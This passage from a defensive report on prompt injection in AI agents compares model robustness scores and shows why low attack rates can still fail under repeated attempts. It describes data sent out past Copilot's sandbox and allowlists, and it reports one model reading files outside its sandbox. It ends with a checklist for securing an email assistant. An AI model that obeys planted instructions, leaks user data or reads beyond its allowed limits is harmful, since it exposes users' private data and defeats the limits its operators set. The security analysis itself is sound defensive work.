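OpenAI's models also do worse on indirect injection than on direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes this pattern for GPT-5.6. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the newer GPT-6 Sol's robustness scores as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. On these figures, about 3 in 100 indirect attacks succeeded. The two companies used different tests, so we can't tell from these scores whose model is safer.

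Training can help small models too. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut successful attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 27.1% to 5.6%. The share of tasks the model completed when not under attack rose from 25% to about 44%. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence built on the same model, reduced successful attacks further, to 1.4%, but left task completion at 25%.

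Both of those results come from fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Narisetty and colleagues cite, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

### Why a low rate may not be enough

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. In general, for a success rate p and n attempts:

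```
chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much easier than others. If attempts succeed 10% of the time against one assistant in ten and never against the other nine, the average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts against one randomly chosen assistant has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

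In tests, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding environments. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with 100, while independence would predict about 99%. In Anthropic's September card, the earlier coding attacker succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning mode on and no injection filters. With 200 attempts per scenario, it broke 7 of the 40 scenarios, while independence would predict about 18.

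Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker can learn from each failure, and wording that works on one assistant will probably work on others that use the same model. Anthropic's example is one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. It may fail everywhere or work in a large share of them, and an average rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

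Isolation limits the damage after an attack has manipulated the model. A sandbox restricts which files and networks the agent's code can reach, and a list of permitted destinations restricts where the agent or the user's browser can send requests.

Most evidence on whether these limits hold comes from cases where they failed, so it doesn't show how many attacks they stopped. ChatMate and one of the ReLeak attacks got around the network restrictions on Microsoft 365 Copilot's sandbox. According to Anthropic's September card, an outside tester saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in a few isolated cases.

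A permitted destination can also pass data on to an attacker, as Bing did in SearchLeak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the simpler example of a sandbox that allows email, where an attacker can still use planted instructions to send out private data in a plausible message. A list of permitted destinations therefore works best when those destinations can't forward data elsewhere.

Meta suggests a stricter rule for web requests that would let an agent visit only addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones it constructs itself. This would have stopped the image attacks on Copilot if the rule had also applied to the browser, because each attack needed a new address containing the stolen data.

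### Containment or better models

David C and Meta argue for containing prompt injection, which Meta calls an unsolved weakness of all language models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable guarantees. They note that image-recognition systems can still be fooled by deliberately misleading pictures after more than a decade of research. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OpenAI has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

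Others expect better models to make successful attacks rare. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browser agents, citing tests in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. GitHub's Michael Stepankin is more cautious but also expects models to improve. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary that welcomes Meta's approach, says some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believe prompt injection can be fixed, but doesn't name them.

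The optimists and the supporters of containment are partly thinking of different attackers. Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all the attacks that had worked on other models, which is good evidence for the optimists' view of copied or untargeted attacks. Its results against the stronger coding attacker support containment wherever an attacker can try repeatedly and success would cause serious harm. Limits on tools can't prevent misleading summaries, so better models are still needed to prevent those.

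Containment also places less responsibility on users. Simon Willison, quoted in VentureBeat, objects to telling non-programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". A rule that blocks the action protects them even if they don't recognise the attack.

### An assistant that reads company email

Suppose a furniture company gives its staff an assistant that reads their email, searches shared folders and sends replies. The company should start with limits that hold even if the model is fooled:

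1. Require a login. The company can't apply each employee's permissions until the assistant knows who is asking. To check, open its link in a browser that isn't signed in to a company account. It should refuse to answer anything.
2. Run it under each employee's own rights, and remove access to folders it doesn't need. This reduces what a misled assistant can find. To check, put an invented code word in a file that a test employee can't open, then ask for the word from that employee's account.
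3. Stop it from sending email by itself once it has read a message from outside. It can still write drafts for the employee to send. To check, email it a harmless instruction from an outside account to send a code word to a test mailbox, and then ask an ordinary question about that email. Nothing should arrive, however the instruction is worded.
4. Close the other ways out, such as images that load automatically, web requests and code with network access. Limits on email don't cover these. To check, make a test reply include an image from a server the company controls, and look for any request in that server's log. The request may come from the vendor's servers instead of the employee's browser.
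5. Require approval for the few remaining actions that are hard to undo, and show the full content and recipient. People pay less attention when requests are frequent. To check, occasionally insert a wrong recipient in a drill and count how many employees notice.
6. Turn on the vendor's injection filters. They come late in the order because they make attacks less likely to succeed but don't limit the damage. To check, run the same planted emails and ordinary tasks with the filters on and off, and compare both results.
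7. Repeat the checks after every major update, because new functions can open new ways out. Review the assistant's stored memory and its logs too. The test attack from step 3 should appear in the logs, with the account and tool it tried to use.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) supports the second and third steps with the point that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent is allowed to take. The steps also match the 2026 list of risks for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, and earlier official guidance:

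| Step | Risk on OWASP's 2026 list | Related official guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Login | Identity and privilege abuse | CISA and its partners: products should be safe out of the box |
| 2. Access rights | Identity and privilege abuse | ETSI: grant only the permissions a function requires |
| 3. Sending email | Agent goal hijack; tool misuse | David C: reduce the model's privileges when it reads a stranger's text |
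| 4. Other ways out | Tool misuse; unexpected code execution | David C: use limits that ordinary software enforces |
| 5. Approval | Human-agent trust exploitation | ASD's ACSC and partners: the example of an agent that could approve payments unnoticed |
| 6. Filters | Agent goal hijack | David C: such measures reduce the risk but don't remove it |
| 7. Repeated checks | Memory and context poisoning | ASD's ACSC and partners: don't review permissions only at the start |

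If the company buys a ready-made assistant, the vendor may control much of step 4. If that check fails, the company can keep outside email or confidential folders away from the assistant until the vendor fixes the problem.
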